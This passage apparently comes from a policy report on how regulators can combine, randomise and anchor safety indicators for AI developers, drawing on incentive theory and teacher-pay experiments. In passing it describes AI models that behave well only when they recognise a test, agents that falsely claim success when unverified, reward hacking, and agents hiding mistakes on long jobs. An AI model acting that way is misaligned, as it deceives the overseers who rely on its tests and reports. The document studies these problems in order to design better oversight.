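To find shared weaknesses, the regulator can look for what the indicators have in common. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items were vulnerable to the same cause. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss dangerous pressure because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share, or because someone miscalibrated both. Rausand advises engineers to look for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. For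 AI indicators, the equivalents would include the same AI judge, test environment, team at the developer and clues that let a model recognise a test. Shared clues are especially serious for loss of control, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass every test-based indicator.

In the beta-factor model, a common cause affects every component, but some real causes affect only a few. Suppose two of the three indicators use the same AI judge and the third relies on customer complaints. The developer's chance of gaming all three is then (0.06 + 0.24 × 0.24) × 0.3, or about 0.035, which is about half the chance when all three share one weakness. Adding one indicator from a separate source can therefore reduce this chance more than adding several from the same source.

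These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them for AI developers. But as long as there is a shared part, it soon dominates, whatever the exact values.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A regulator cannot detect an error shared by all its indicators by checking how far they disagree. Suppose three indicators score an agent's safety at 78, 80 and 82. The errors are −2, 0 and +2 if its true safety is 80, and +18, +20 and +22 if it is 60, but the scores and their spread are the same in both cases.

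Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If any quantity that varies from case to case is added to the true quality and subtracted from every indicator's error, all the scores stay the same, so no calculation based on the scores alone can detect the change. The regulator therefore cannot work out r from the scores. Two indicators may rise and fall together because both track safety well or because they share the same error.

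A regulator that trusts whichever set of indicators agrees more can choose the less accurate set. If each indicator is typically off by 10 points, the average of three is off by about 7 points at r = 0.3 and by nearly 10 at r = 0.9, even though the scores lie much closer together at r = 0.9.

The regulator therefore needs an anchor, a measurement of true quality from outside the set. For a mathematics question, the anchor can be the correct answer, but for most other tasks it has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the indicators. Comparing three indicators with one noisy anchor would therefore make them seem to share an error even if they didn't.

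Two anchors solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the indicators. For each case, the regulator subtracts each anchor from the average score and multiplies the two differences. Averaged over many cases, the anchors' errors cancel, leaving the variance of the average score's error. In a simulation, this method came within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625.

Real data are harder to work with. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges as anchors and found that their ratings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one was a poor guide to quality there. They also tried to certify a limit on the error of their panel of judges with 80 pairs of answers, but estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000. A regulator is unlikely to have that much evidence on loss of control, but it could still use an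 anchor to detect that something is wrong with the indicators, without measuring how much.

### Incident records as an anchor

Lagging indicators are natural candidates for the anchor because they come from a different process than the developer's tests. A customer's complaint about a deleted database doesn't depend on the developer's test environment or AI judge, and an agent that behaves well only in tests will still cause incidents in real use.

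At a breach rate of 4%, the invented developer's agent leaves 400 uncaught breaches a year. Suppose one in 20 of these leads to a complaint to the regulator, or 20 a year. If new tests put the breach rate at 2% and the gain is real, complaints should fall to about 10. If the developer has only gamed the tests, complaints should stay near 20, and the chance of seeing 10 or fewer is about 1%. The regulator doesn't need to know what share of breaches leads to complaints, as long as that share stays the same.

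This works much less well for rare events. Suppose serious incidents happen once a year on average. The probability of a year without any is 37% if the risk is unchanged and 61% if it has halved, so one such year is only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Three years in a row without an incident would have a probability of about 5% at the old rate. For loss of control, the anchor can only be a record of smaller incidents.

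Incidents also come too late, because they accumulate only after release, and by the time there are enough to judge a model, the developer may have replaced it. The regulator then learns whether the developer tested the old model honestly, which helps it decide how far to trust the developer's next results but does not protect anyone from the old model.

Under-reporting is harder to correct because it may be deliberate. If the share of breaches that reach the regulator falls from one in 20 to one in 40, complaints drop from 20 to 10 with no change in safety. In Su's model, an agent that earns a bonus for each success it claims does best by always claiming success if nobody verifies the claims. A developer that supplies both the test results and the incident count has a similar incentive. The errors in the anchor are then related to the errors in the indicators, so the anchor no longer meets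 the condition that makes it useful.

The regulator can reduce this problem by collecting complaints directly from customers, or by having outside reviewers read a random sample of the agent's real logs. Ideally, the second source would be an audit measure, with no reward or penalty attached, used only to check whether gains on the first measure are real. Using both gives two anchors with different weaknesses, since customers may not notice a breach and reviewers may misread a log. If the regulator fines developers for each incident, they have a reason to hide incidents, which weakens the anchor. Penalizing concealment more heavily than incidents would offset some of that.

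### Effort follows the measures

Indicators also change the work they measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard economic model of this. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent (a person or firm, not an AI) to do several tasks. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, only imperfect signals of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus an amount that depends on those signals.

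One of their examples is a teacher who should teach both basic skills and creative thinking, when tests can measure only basic skills. Suppose the teacher minds only the total hours worked, not how they are split between the two tasks. The teacher then spends each extra hour on whichever task pays more, and divides time between them only if both pay the same at the margin. Teaching creative thinking earns nothing extra, so any bonus for test scores pulls effort away from it. If the principal wants both, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

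In the more general version, the two tasks may compete less directly for the agent's effort. The best reward for the measured task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. For example, if B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the expression equals 6. If work on one task makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, it equals 14. Noise in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk reduce the reward.

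For the invented developer, the sign of C₁₂ depends on whether better behaviour in tests carries over to long unsupervised jobs, which the theory cannot determine. If training on file-handling scenarios also makes the agent more careful in those jobs, the regulator should reward test results strongly. If the training only takes engineers away from work on those jobs, a strong reward does harm.

The advice to reward nothing also assumes that the agent does some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy working up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches. An AI company racing its competitors may do little safety work unless someone rewards or requires it. In that case, a regulator with imperfect indicators may do better than one with none.

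Another remedy from Holmstrom and Milgrom is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could likewise keep the people who investigate unfamiliar dangers apart from the team responsible for test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting competing activities when performance on the main task is hard to measure. For example, a regulator that cannot measure the risk of long unsupervised jobs could limit their length.

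A larger portfolio helps by leaving fewer tasks unmeasured, but AI agents may add new tasks faster than regulators can measure them. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to an AI system that its designer trains with a limited set of measures. They prove that the system puts too little effort into whatever the measures leave out, unless it has fully adopted the designer's goals. They then assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that interacting pairs of tools add more.

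If one in five pairs of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 aspects to check, and one with 40 tools has at least 196. A regulator that can run only one check per tool would cover about half of the first agent's aspects and a fifth of the second's. Wang and Huang assume that every aspect needs its own check. This is probably too pessimistic for lagging indicators, because a record of damage can reflect failures from any combination of tools.

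### Average, worst score or product

A regulator that wants a single verdict has to combine its indicators, and the rule it picks determines which ones the developer works on next. For example, the rule would determine how a developer with three safety scores divides six weeks of staff time among them.

| Indicator | Score now | Weeks per extra point | Score after six weeks on it |
|---|---|---|---|
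| Rule-breaking tests | 80 | 1 | 86 |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 60 | 1.2 | 65 |
| Resistance to outside attackers | 40 | 2.5 | 42.4 |

If the regulator averages the scores, a point on any of them counts the same, so the developer works on rule-breaking tests, where a point takes the least work. If the regulator multiplies the scores, the percentage gain matters. Six weeks of work raises the catch rate by about 8%, the test score by 7.5% or resistance to attackers by 6%, so the developer works on the catch rate. If only the worst score counts, the developer has to work on resistance to attackers, its lowest score.

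Averages are the easiest of these to game, because one inflated score makes up for neglect elsewhere. The *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools is a weighted average, with 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for faculty resources. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, report that some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise their median admissions test score, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

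Judging by the worst score removes the gain from inflating the others. But it lets the developer's 80 and 60 slide towards 40 without lowering its result, and it rewards gaming whichever indicator is lowest. It also penalizes honest developers. If an agent's true safety is 70 on three independent indicators that are each typically off by 10 points, its worst score will average about 61.5. The penalty changes with the number of indicators, so the regulator cannot compare worst scores from before and after it adds one.

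A product falls between the two, though how well it resists gaming depends on what the regulator multiplies. If it multiplies safety scores, one very low score drags down the whole result, but if it multiplies failure rates, one very low rate can offset high ones. For example, if the regulator multiplies the breach rate by the share of breaches that reviewers miss, a developer that games its breach rate down to zero also brings the product to zero, however poor its reviewers are.

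How indicators are combined should depend on how the dangers combine. Ederer and colleagues summarise a model by MacDonald and Marx in which the agent would rather specialise but the principal needs both tasks done. The more the principal needs them done together, the more the best contract increases the reward for success on one task when the other also succeeds. This favours multiplying the scores or using the lowest one when good performance in one area cannot make up for failure in another, such as when an agent follows rules in tests but any attacker can take it over. Where one safeguard can replace another, an average wastes less effort.

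Afrin and Shihab found no rule for combining the scores of five AI judges that clearly beat a plain average at picking good answers, but their test did not involve a developer that could move staff between indicators. A regulator can also publish each score and set a minimum for each. This prevents the worst neglect and keeps the yearly results readable, although developers may then aim just above each minimum. Random weights can also discourage specialising.

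### Who chooses the indicators

All these calculations take the set of indicators as given. In practice the developer knows far more than the regulator about what can be measured, and will probably propose many of the indicators.

*Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator that can collect and verify any measure it knows about but is unaware of some measures. The evaluator offers an agent a price for a job. The agent sees what the job will cost and accepts if the price covers it. Before the evaluator sets its price, the agent can reveal a measure that helps predict the cost. It cannot lie about the measure's values.

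In an invented example of these incentives, a job is worth 100 to the evaluator. It costs the agent 10 or 30, with probability one third each, or 60 or 75, with probability one sixth each. Without further information, the evaluator does best to offer 30. The agent then earns 20 on jobs that cost 10, breaks even on those that cost 30 and refuses the rest, for an average profit of about 6.7.

If the agent reveals a measure that picks out the two expensive kinds of job, the evaluator offers 75 for those and still offers 30 for the rest. The agent then also earns 15 on jobs that cost 60, and its average profit rises to about 9.2. If it instead reveals a measure that picks out the cheapest jobs, the evaluator pays only 10 for them, and the agent's profit disappears. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that agents prefer to reveal measures that single out their hardest tasks and to hide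 measures that single out their easiest. They give the example of a university that tells a government funder how many low-income students it admits but not how much it expects from private donors.

An AI developer may behave similarly, although the evaluator in the model is buying a service, not looking for danger. The developer would volunteer indicators that show how hard it is to supervise long jobs, because they support a request for looser limits or more time. It would not disclose an internal measure showing that a cheap fix would prevent most breaches, since the regulator could then demand the fix. A set of indicators chosen by the developer would therefore have predictable gaps, and the indicators would probably share blind spots, which raises both r and β.

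Wang and colleagues also find that an agent sometimes prefers revealing a measure with random noise added to revealing it fully or hiding it, and that both sides can gain from this. A regulator might therefore accept noisy figures on a sensitive measure if it would otherwise never learn that the measure exists. It could also require developers to list every safety measure they track internally, then choose some of the indicators itself. In the model, the evaluator can obtain any measure it knows exists, so the list alone would remove most of the developer's advantage.

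## Theory: what unpredictable measurement changes

Unpredictable tests are an old remedy for selective preparation. In 1830, while drafting a constitution, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for government posts should not know which part of a subject the examiners would choose. They would then have to prepare for all of it, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer and colleagues quote this passage and point to a modern version of the argument, a 2004 article in which Bevan and Hood recommended that officials assess English hospitals with more randomness and less transparency. Bevan and Hood compared this to an unseen examination, for which students find it safest to revise the whole syllabus.

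The argument assumes that students want to avoid risk. A student who finds history easy and chemistry hard could revise only history and hope for a history question. Whether the student does so depends on how much harder chemistry is and how much the student fears a bad result. A regulator that picks its indicators or weights at random likewise has to consider how much harder some indicators are for AI developers to improve, and how much developers fear a bad result.

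### A coin toss between two tasks

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort on one task makes effort on another more burdensome. They assume that the agent knows which of two tasks is less burdensome, but the principal doesn't. The original model concerns an employer who pays wages, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator that rewards a developer.

Suppose the regulator scores the developer on rule-breaking tests and on resistance to outside attackers. A point on one takes the developer 20% more effort than a point on the other, and only the developer knows which. If the regulator announces the same reward for a point on either, the developer works only on the easier one.

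A regulator that knew which task took the developer more effort would pay 20% more for that task. A regulator that didn't know could offer two price lists and let the developer choose. List A pays 10 for a point on tests and 12 for a point on resistance to attackers, and list B does the reverse. Suppose a point on tests takes 1 unit of effort and a point on resistance takes 1.2. Under list A, a unit of effort earns 10 on either task, so the developer would be willing to split its effort. Under list B, a unit of effort on tests earns 12, so the developer picks list B and does no work on resistance. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published rates can make both kinds of developer, those who find tests easier and those who find resistance easier, work on both tasks, even if the regulator adds fixed payments to make one list more attractive.

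Now suppose the regulator announces that it will toss a coin and reward only the indicator that the coin selects. A developer that has worked only on tests earns a lot if the coin picks tests and nothing if it picks attackers. If the developer dislikes risk, an extra unit of reward is worth more to it in the bad outcome than in the good one, and the only way to earn more in the bad outcome is to work on the costlier task. The developer therefore moves effort there until the extra value offsets the extra cost. In this example, it stops when a unit of reward is worth 1.2 times as much in the bad outcome as in the good one. The difference between its progress on the cheaper task and on the costlier one is then

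gap in points = ln(λ) / (A × p)

Here λ is the ratio of the two costs, p is the reward per point, and A measures how quickly extra reward loses value to the developer as its total reward rises. If p is 1, the developer makes 52% of its progress on the cheaper task when A is 10, 55% when A is 4, and 71% when A is 1. When A is below about 0.4, the developer ignores the costlier task, as it would with published rates. A laboratory experiment later tested the coin toss on people.

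Ederer and colleagues show that if the principal has no idea which task the agent prefers, it doesn't have to prove in advance that the coin is fair. When the principal picks the rule while the agent is working, the only stable outcome is the same as with a coin known to be fair.

An employer can also pick the rule after seeing the results. It would choose the one that pays the agent less, which puts the heavier weight on the task where the agent did worse. The agent expects this, so it balances its effort even more, and it bears less risk than if a coin toss decided the rule. If the other task carries no reward, this amounts to judging by the worst score, with no randomness. A regulator has no wage bill to save, so it would have to commit to the rule in advance. Otherwise it could choose afterwards to favour a friend, as Manheim warned.

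### When published weights do better

Choosing at random which indicator to reward raises the pay the agent requires. The agent wants compensation for the risk of the toss, and rewarding only one indicator loses the benefit of averaging the two. If the two indicators' errors are unrelated, the agent needs about twice as much compensation for measurement noise when only one counts as when both count equally. If a regulator imposed penalties instead of paying wages, this added risk would fall on honest developers, some of whom would be penalized through bad luck.

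Ederer and colleagues prove that a suitable published scheme beats the coin toss under any one of three conditions:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds cheaper, or the agent finds both equally costly.
- The agent doesn't fear risk enough for the coin toss to make it work on both tasks.
- The principal values a point on the weaker task at no more than λ times a point on the stronger one, so balance isn't worth its cost.

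AI developers probably have the private knowledge that makes published rates fail. Their engineers know which results a few weeks of training would improve, and a regulator mostly doesn't. One exception is a test that has been public for a year, which is probably easy to improve on, so the regulator can announce a lower weight for it.

Balance also matters for loss of control, at least where a single weakness is enough to cause a disaster. In that case, one point on resistance to attackers may be worth several points on tests.

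AI developers may not fear risk enough for unpredictable measurement to deter gaming. People usually dislike large gambles with their own income, but shareholders can spread their money over many companies, and a company that spends heavily on uncertain research already accepts a lot of risk. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to make a large developer cautious. The regulator would need bigger consequences, or ones that fall on managers personally.

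The form of the penalty matters as well. Ederer and colleagues point out that the coin toss would have no effect in MacDonald and Marx's model, where each task either succeeds or fails and effort raises the chance of success. Suppose a regulator picks one of two tests at random and blocks the release if the agent fails. The developer then cares only about the average of its chances of passing each test, so it puts its effort wherever that raises the average most, however much it fears a block. A fine that grows with the number of breaches fits the theory better than a pass mark.

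If the principal cares enough about balanced effort across tasks, the coin toss beats every published menu in three settings: when the agent finds one task only slightly more burdensome than the other, when the agent strongly dislikes risk and measurement is precise, and when the two indicators' errors are either tiny or almost perfectly correlated. Averaging two indicators with nearly identical errors gains almost nothing, so the principal loses little by rewarding only one of them. Unpredictability is therefore most useful in some of the cases where a portfolio helps least. It doesn't remove the shared error, though, so a trick that games both indicators works whichever one is chosen.

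With more than two tasks, the regulator also has to decide how many to reward. Ederer and colleagues extend their model to many tasks, one of which has a higher effort cost for the agent than the rest. With ten tasks and a 20% difference in effort cost, rewarding five random tasks instead of one makes the gap in effort between that task and the others almost ten times as wide, if total effort stays the same and the agent still does some work on every task. The gap widens because the agent's pay depends less on any one task, so neglecting one is less risky. But five tasks give a much less noisy score than one, so the regulator has to trade balanced effort against precision.

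### Tasks that the regulator doesn't know about

Ederer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure everything it cares about, but it can't do this for loss of control. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator that knows of only some of the tasks that matter. The developer may know of others, for example from its private safety tests, but it doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has.

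In each round, the evaluator announces how it will choose tests and turn the results into a score. The developer trains a model, and then the evaluator draws the tests and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest expected score and, unlike the agent in the coin-toss model, doesn't mind risk.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests, a task that isn't on the list cannot change the score, so the developer gains nothing by working on it. Truong and colleagues prove that every such list can fail. For any published list, they consider a task that the list omits and that is important enough to outweigh the rest. They assume that the model that does best on this task gets less than the top score on the list, so the developer trains the wrong model.

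The proof shows only that such a case always exists. Leaving out a task may do little harm if good results on the listed tests carry over to it.

If the evaluator instead keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random, the developer trains for the tasks it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. For example, a developer whose own tests showed that its agent hides mistakes during long jobs might fix the problem because it suspects the evaluator tests for it too.

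The list must be secret, because if the developer knew it, a random draw from it would change nothing. The developer's expected score would be its average over the whole list. Randomness works in this model only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows, whereas in the coin-toss model it works because the agent fears a bad draw.

How much the random draw helps depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

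4 × B × D

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator will test are from the true importance of each task. It is half the sum of the absolute differences across all tasks. For example, if four tasks matter equally, at 25% each, and the developer thinks their chances of coming up are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, then D is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. If the developer's estimates are 40%, 40%, 20% and 0%, D is 0.3 and the limit is 1.2B. The second limit guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed B, so the theorem is informative only when D is below 0.25.

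Choosing tests at random gives a developer no reason to guard against a danger that nobody has thought of, because the developer does not consider that danger. Random choice also does little if the developer correctly believes that it knows more than the regulator. A regulator therefore benefits from a reputation for knowing more than it does, but that reputation is hard to keep once the developer has seen several years of tests.

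### Noise against leakage

Every published result reveals something about the evaluator's list. Truong and colleagues represent this with a developer that starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter and then updates them each time it sees which tasks came up. If the evaluator draws k tasks a round from an unchanging source, and N tasks exist in all, the share of the developer's beliefs that comes from past tests after t rounds is

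kt / (kt + N)

With N = 400 and k = 8, the developer has seen 400 draws after 50 rounds, so half of its beliefs come from past tests. This share, the leakage term, limits how far the beliefs can drift from what matters, but the resulting loss in safety can be much smaller. If the regulator's tests covered everything that matters in the right proportions, the developer could learn them in the long run without harm. Leakage does damage because the tests are incomplete, so a developer that learns what they cover also learns what it can neglect.

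The regulator can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but the score depends more on luck as a result. If an agent's results have variance σ² across tasks, the average of k random tasks has a variance of about σ²/k. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as when an agent scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. The table shows how the two problems change with k when N is 400.

| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error of the score, out of 100 | Leakage term after 10 rounds | Leakage term after 50 rounds |
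|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The noise makes it harder to follow a trend. With eight tasks a year, an agent's scores in two different years would typically differ by about 25 points, even if its safety hadn't changed. Comparisons between developers in the same year are less affected if they all face the same tasks, because an unusually hard draw lowers everyone's scores. Linking, the statistical method for putting different versions of a test on one scale, can reduce the noise between years.

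### How often to correct the test

An evaluator that keeps improving its list can make the developer's knowledge of earlier rounds go out of date. Truong and colleagues suppose that the evaluator discovers one neglected area in each round and moves a share c of the test's weight to tasks in that area. The more neglected an area is, the more likely the evaluator is to find it. If c is 0.1, the evaluator's initial bias halves about every seven rounds, though some bias remains because each correction covers only a small group of similar tasks.

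Truong and colleagues show that complaints could drive this process. If users try tasks of every kind and are more likely to complain about worse failures, their complaints will point to the biggest gaps. They also suggest using incident reports and regular audits of what the tests cover. A regulator could therefore use lagging indicators to decide how to rotate leading ones. But the method doesn't work where nobody notices the failure, or where the first failure is the catastrophe.

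The correction rate also determines how many tasks the regulator should draw. Old tests lose their value to the developer after about 1/c rounds, so in the long run the developer has about k/c useful observations, and the leakage term settles at k/(cN + k). Adding this to the variance of the score gives the total cost per round:

σ²/k + k/(cN + k)

If cN is greater than σ², the sum is smallest when

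k = σcN / (√(cN) − σ)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the regulator corrects the equivalent of 40 tasks per round, for example 10% of 400. Then cN is 40 and the best k is 20/(6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4. The sum of variance and leakage is about 0.15 with three or four tasks, 0.20 with eight and 0.27 with one. Even near the best k, the score is typically off by about 27 points, which is a lot for a regulator that wants to tell a safe developer from a careless one. The formula also weights variance and leakage equally. A regulator that cared more about comparing results would draw more tasks and accept more leakage.

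Faster correction allows a larger draw. If the regulator corrects 80 task-equivalents a round, the best k rises to about 4.7, and if it corrects only four, the best k falls to about 1.3. Truong and colleagues observe that many benchmark owners instead make the worst choice on both counts, publishing every task and seldom updating them.

### A simulated developer

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation that used results from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. From 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills. They then built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of them, and those 90 needed only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed training capacity to divide among the eight skills.

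When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer specialised in what they measured, and publishing more of them didn't help. With a secret random draw, the developer's model came close to the best possible one, but only if the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough test data of its own. A developer that lacked either did much worse. Secrecy therefore helps much less with newcomers than with developers that already understand the dangers.

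In a second test, the game ran for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss grew over time, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction rates of 10% and 20%, it rose at first and then fell. All the losses were small, at most about 0.006. For 32 tasks a round without correction, the leakage term reaches 0.94 by the end, so the theoretical limit was more than a hundred times the actual loss. This is reassuring about leakage, but it also means the formula for the best k may greatly overstate the danger it balances against noise.

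In the simulation, which used a σ of about 1.4, the formula recommended drawing about 10 tasks at a correction rate of 1%, where the best number was 3, and about 12 at a rate of 10%, where the best was 34. Truong and colleagues still consider it a usable rule, because at the higher rate a wide range of choices gave nearly the same cost. A regulator could use it to see which way to adjust the number of tasks, but not to set that number.

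### What the models leave out

The simulation shows what the theory implies for a developer that behaves as the theory assumes. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the developer's beliefs, which outsiders can't always measure and which may be inconsistent. They also assume a perfectly rational developer and an idealised process of correction. Real developers may take longer to exploit what they learn, because retraining a model for new tests takes engineering work. This delay would make leakage less harmful than in the theory.

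The model also leaves out other difficulties with unpredictable testing. It assumes the evaluator can always find new tasks to add, but HELM, a public collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. If each benchmark counts as one task and each year as one round, HELM's correction is four tasks a round. With σ at 0.5, the formula then implies that the evaluator should draw only one task, which would make the score mostly a matter of chance. Truong and colleagues also note that private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to audit, so the public has to trust the evaluator more.

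Both models also assume that the party under test chooses its effort before the draw. This is roughly true of a developer that finishes training before the regulator picks the tests, but not of an AI model that recognises a test while taking it, because the AI can choose how to behave after seeing the task.

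## Experiments with people

The case for random rewards depends on how people respond to risk. Gallo and Meyer tested this in a laboratory experiment that compared random with fixed rewards, based on the two-task model of Ederer and colleagues. Random rewards reduced gaming, especially among subjects who disliked risk, as the model predicts. But they also reduced subjects' total effort.

Suppose a developer spends nine weeks on rule-breaking tests and one on resistance to attackers when rewards are fixed, but five weeks on the tests and three on resistance when rewards are random. Its work is more balanced under random rewards, but the total falls from ten weeks to eight, so the regulator gains only where balance matters more than total effort.

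Laboratory subjects resemble managers whose own pay depends on the draw more than they resemble a large company, whose lawyers could challenge it afterwards.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Audit measures are rare because somebody has to pay for a second measurement that isn't used to make decisions. One exception comes from western Kenya, where a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in 1998 and 1999. The schools were chosen at random from a group of 100, and *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared them with the other 50.

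The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Schools won them for their pupils' average score on district exams, or for improvement in it. To prevent gaming, the charity counted only pupils enrolled at the start, so a school could not recruit strong pupils for the exam. It also gave absentees a very low score, so teachers could not gain by keeping weak pupils at home. On most papers an absent pupil scored 15 out of 100, while guessing would earn about 25.

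The table shows how prize schools differed from the others in the second year. Test scores are in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

| Measure | Counted towards prizes | Difference in prize schools |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | Yes | +0.22 |
| Enrolled pupils who took the district exam | Yes | +7.6 percentage points |
| Scores of pupils who took it | Yes | +0.14 |
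| Pupils who dropped out | Yes | No clear change |
| Scores on the charity's separate exam | No | About zero |
| Teacher attendance | No | About zero |
| Revision sessions, as reported by headmasters | No | +7.4 percentage points |

About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. The average score was 38, so a typical absentee who turned up added about 23 points to the school's total on each multiple-choice paper without learning anything more. Dropouts also lowered a school's score, but dropout rates did not fall, apparently because teachers found it easier to raise the score by getting more pupils to sit the exam.

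The other third came from higher exam scores, and some of that was exam technique. Pupils in prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. The charity's separate exam, which did not affect the prizes, consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions by the second year, and prize schools did no better on it than other schools.

That exam alone could not settle the matter. Its estimated effect was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.11, and its result was not statistically different from the district exam's. Several unrewarded measures strengthen the case for gaming. Unannounced visits showed that teachers missed school as often as before. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said the programme had led them to set more homework, but pupils reported no difference. A regulator that relied on a developer's own account of its safety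 work might hear similarly unsupported claims.

The teachers took time to learn how the formula worked. The gain on the formula was 0.13 in the first year and 0.22 in the second, and some teachers had not fully realised before the first prize ceremony that absent pupils hurt their chances. A company with lawyers would understand such a formula from the start. The gain vanished once the prizes stopped. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent programme might have led teachers to invest in lasting learning. A developer with a long horizon might similarly invest in lasting improvements, but it would also have more time to find tricks.

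### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial produced much better results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh for two years. Teachers' bonuses depended on their own pupils' results in 100 schools and on the whole school's results in another 100. The remaining 100 schools offered no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

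After two years, pupils in bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language, the two subjects that earned bonuses. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, which did not. The researchers found no sign that teachers had gamed the scheme, and pupils were no more likely to leave the bonus schools.

The tests also included questions that were hard to drill for. An earlier version of the study, Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), separated "mechanical" questions from "conceptual" ones meant to test understanding, and found significant gains on both. Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious. Some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, so exam technique could have helped on those too.

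In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, effort on the rewarded subjects seems to have helped the unrewarded ones, or at least not to have taken effort away from them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest two reasons. First, an earlier survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching, so a bonus could lead teachers to work more instead of shifting effort between subjects. Second, where exams dominate schooling, preparing for them may differ little from good teaching.

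The first reason cannot be the full explanation, because Kenyan teachers were absent about 20% of the time and the prizes still produced mostly narrow gains. The size of the group may matter, since Kenya's prizes went to whole schools. In India, individual and school-wide bonuses worked equally well in the first year, but after two years the gains were 0.28 for individual bonuses and 0.15 for school-wide ones, a difference that was only weakly significant. Even so, India's school-wide bonuses appear to have improved learning more than Kenya's prizes did, so differences in teacher training, tests and the schemes themselves are also possible explanations.

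The Indian result may not hold elsewhere. Two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, found that performance pay did not improve pupils' learning. Social Programs That Work, which reviews evidence from randomised trials, warns that the Indian findings apply to a setting with low teacher effort and low achievement.

An AI developer that has neglected safety is in a similar position, but one whose safety team is already stretched would have to divert effort from other work. The regulator would struggle to tell these two developers apart from the rewarded indicators alone. In the experiments, those indicators rose in both countries, and the unrewarded exams distinguished them. But a bonus of 3% of pay gives a teacher far less reason to game a measure than a blocked release gives a company, so the absence of gaming in India is weak evidence that companies would not do it.

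### A public rule that is hard to game

An audit measure catches gaming after the fact. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried to predict gaming and allow for it in the rule, so that the rule could be public. They called the first version of their study *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The later title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), fits their findings better.

They built a smartphone app for 1,557 people in Nairobi, modelled on lenders that set credit limits according to how customers use their phones. Such lenders keep their rules secret, which prevents gaming only for a while. One fraudster spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

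The researchers first measured how easily people could fake each behaviour. Each week the app offered randomly chosen rewards, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Texts were easy to fake and calls were harder. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to fake than incoming ones. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

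They then modelled what each person would do under any given rule. Suppose a rule gives a behaviour a weight of β, and changing the behaviour by an amount d costs a person ½cd², where c measures how hard it is to fake. The person does best to change it by

β/c

which raises the score by β²/c. If everybody had the same c, everybody's score would rise equally, and the rule's designer could simply subtract the increase. Trouble comes from differences between people. With a weight of 2, a person with a c of 1 gains 4 points and one with a c of 4 gains 1 point, a gap of 3 points that has nothing to do with what the rule should measure. Halving the weight cuts the gap to 0.75.

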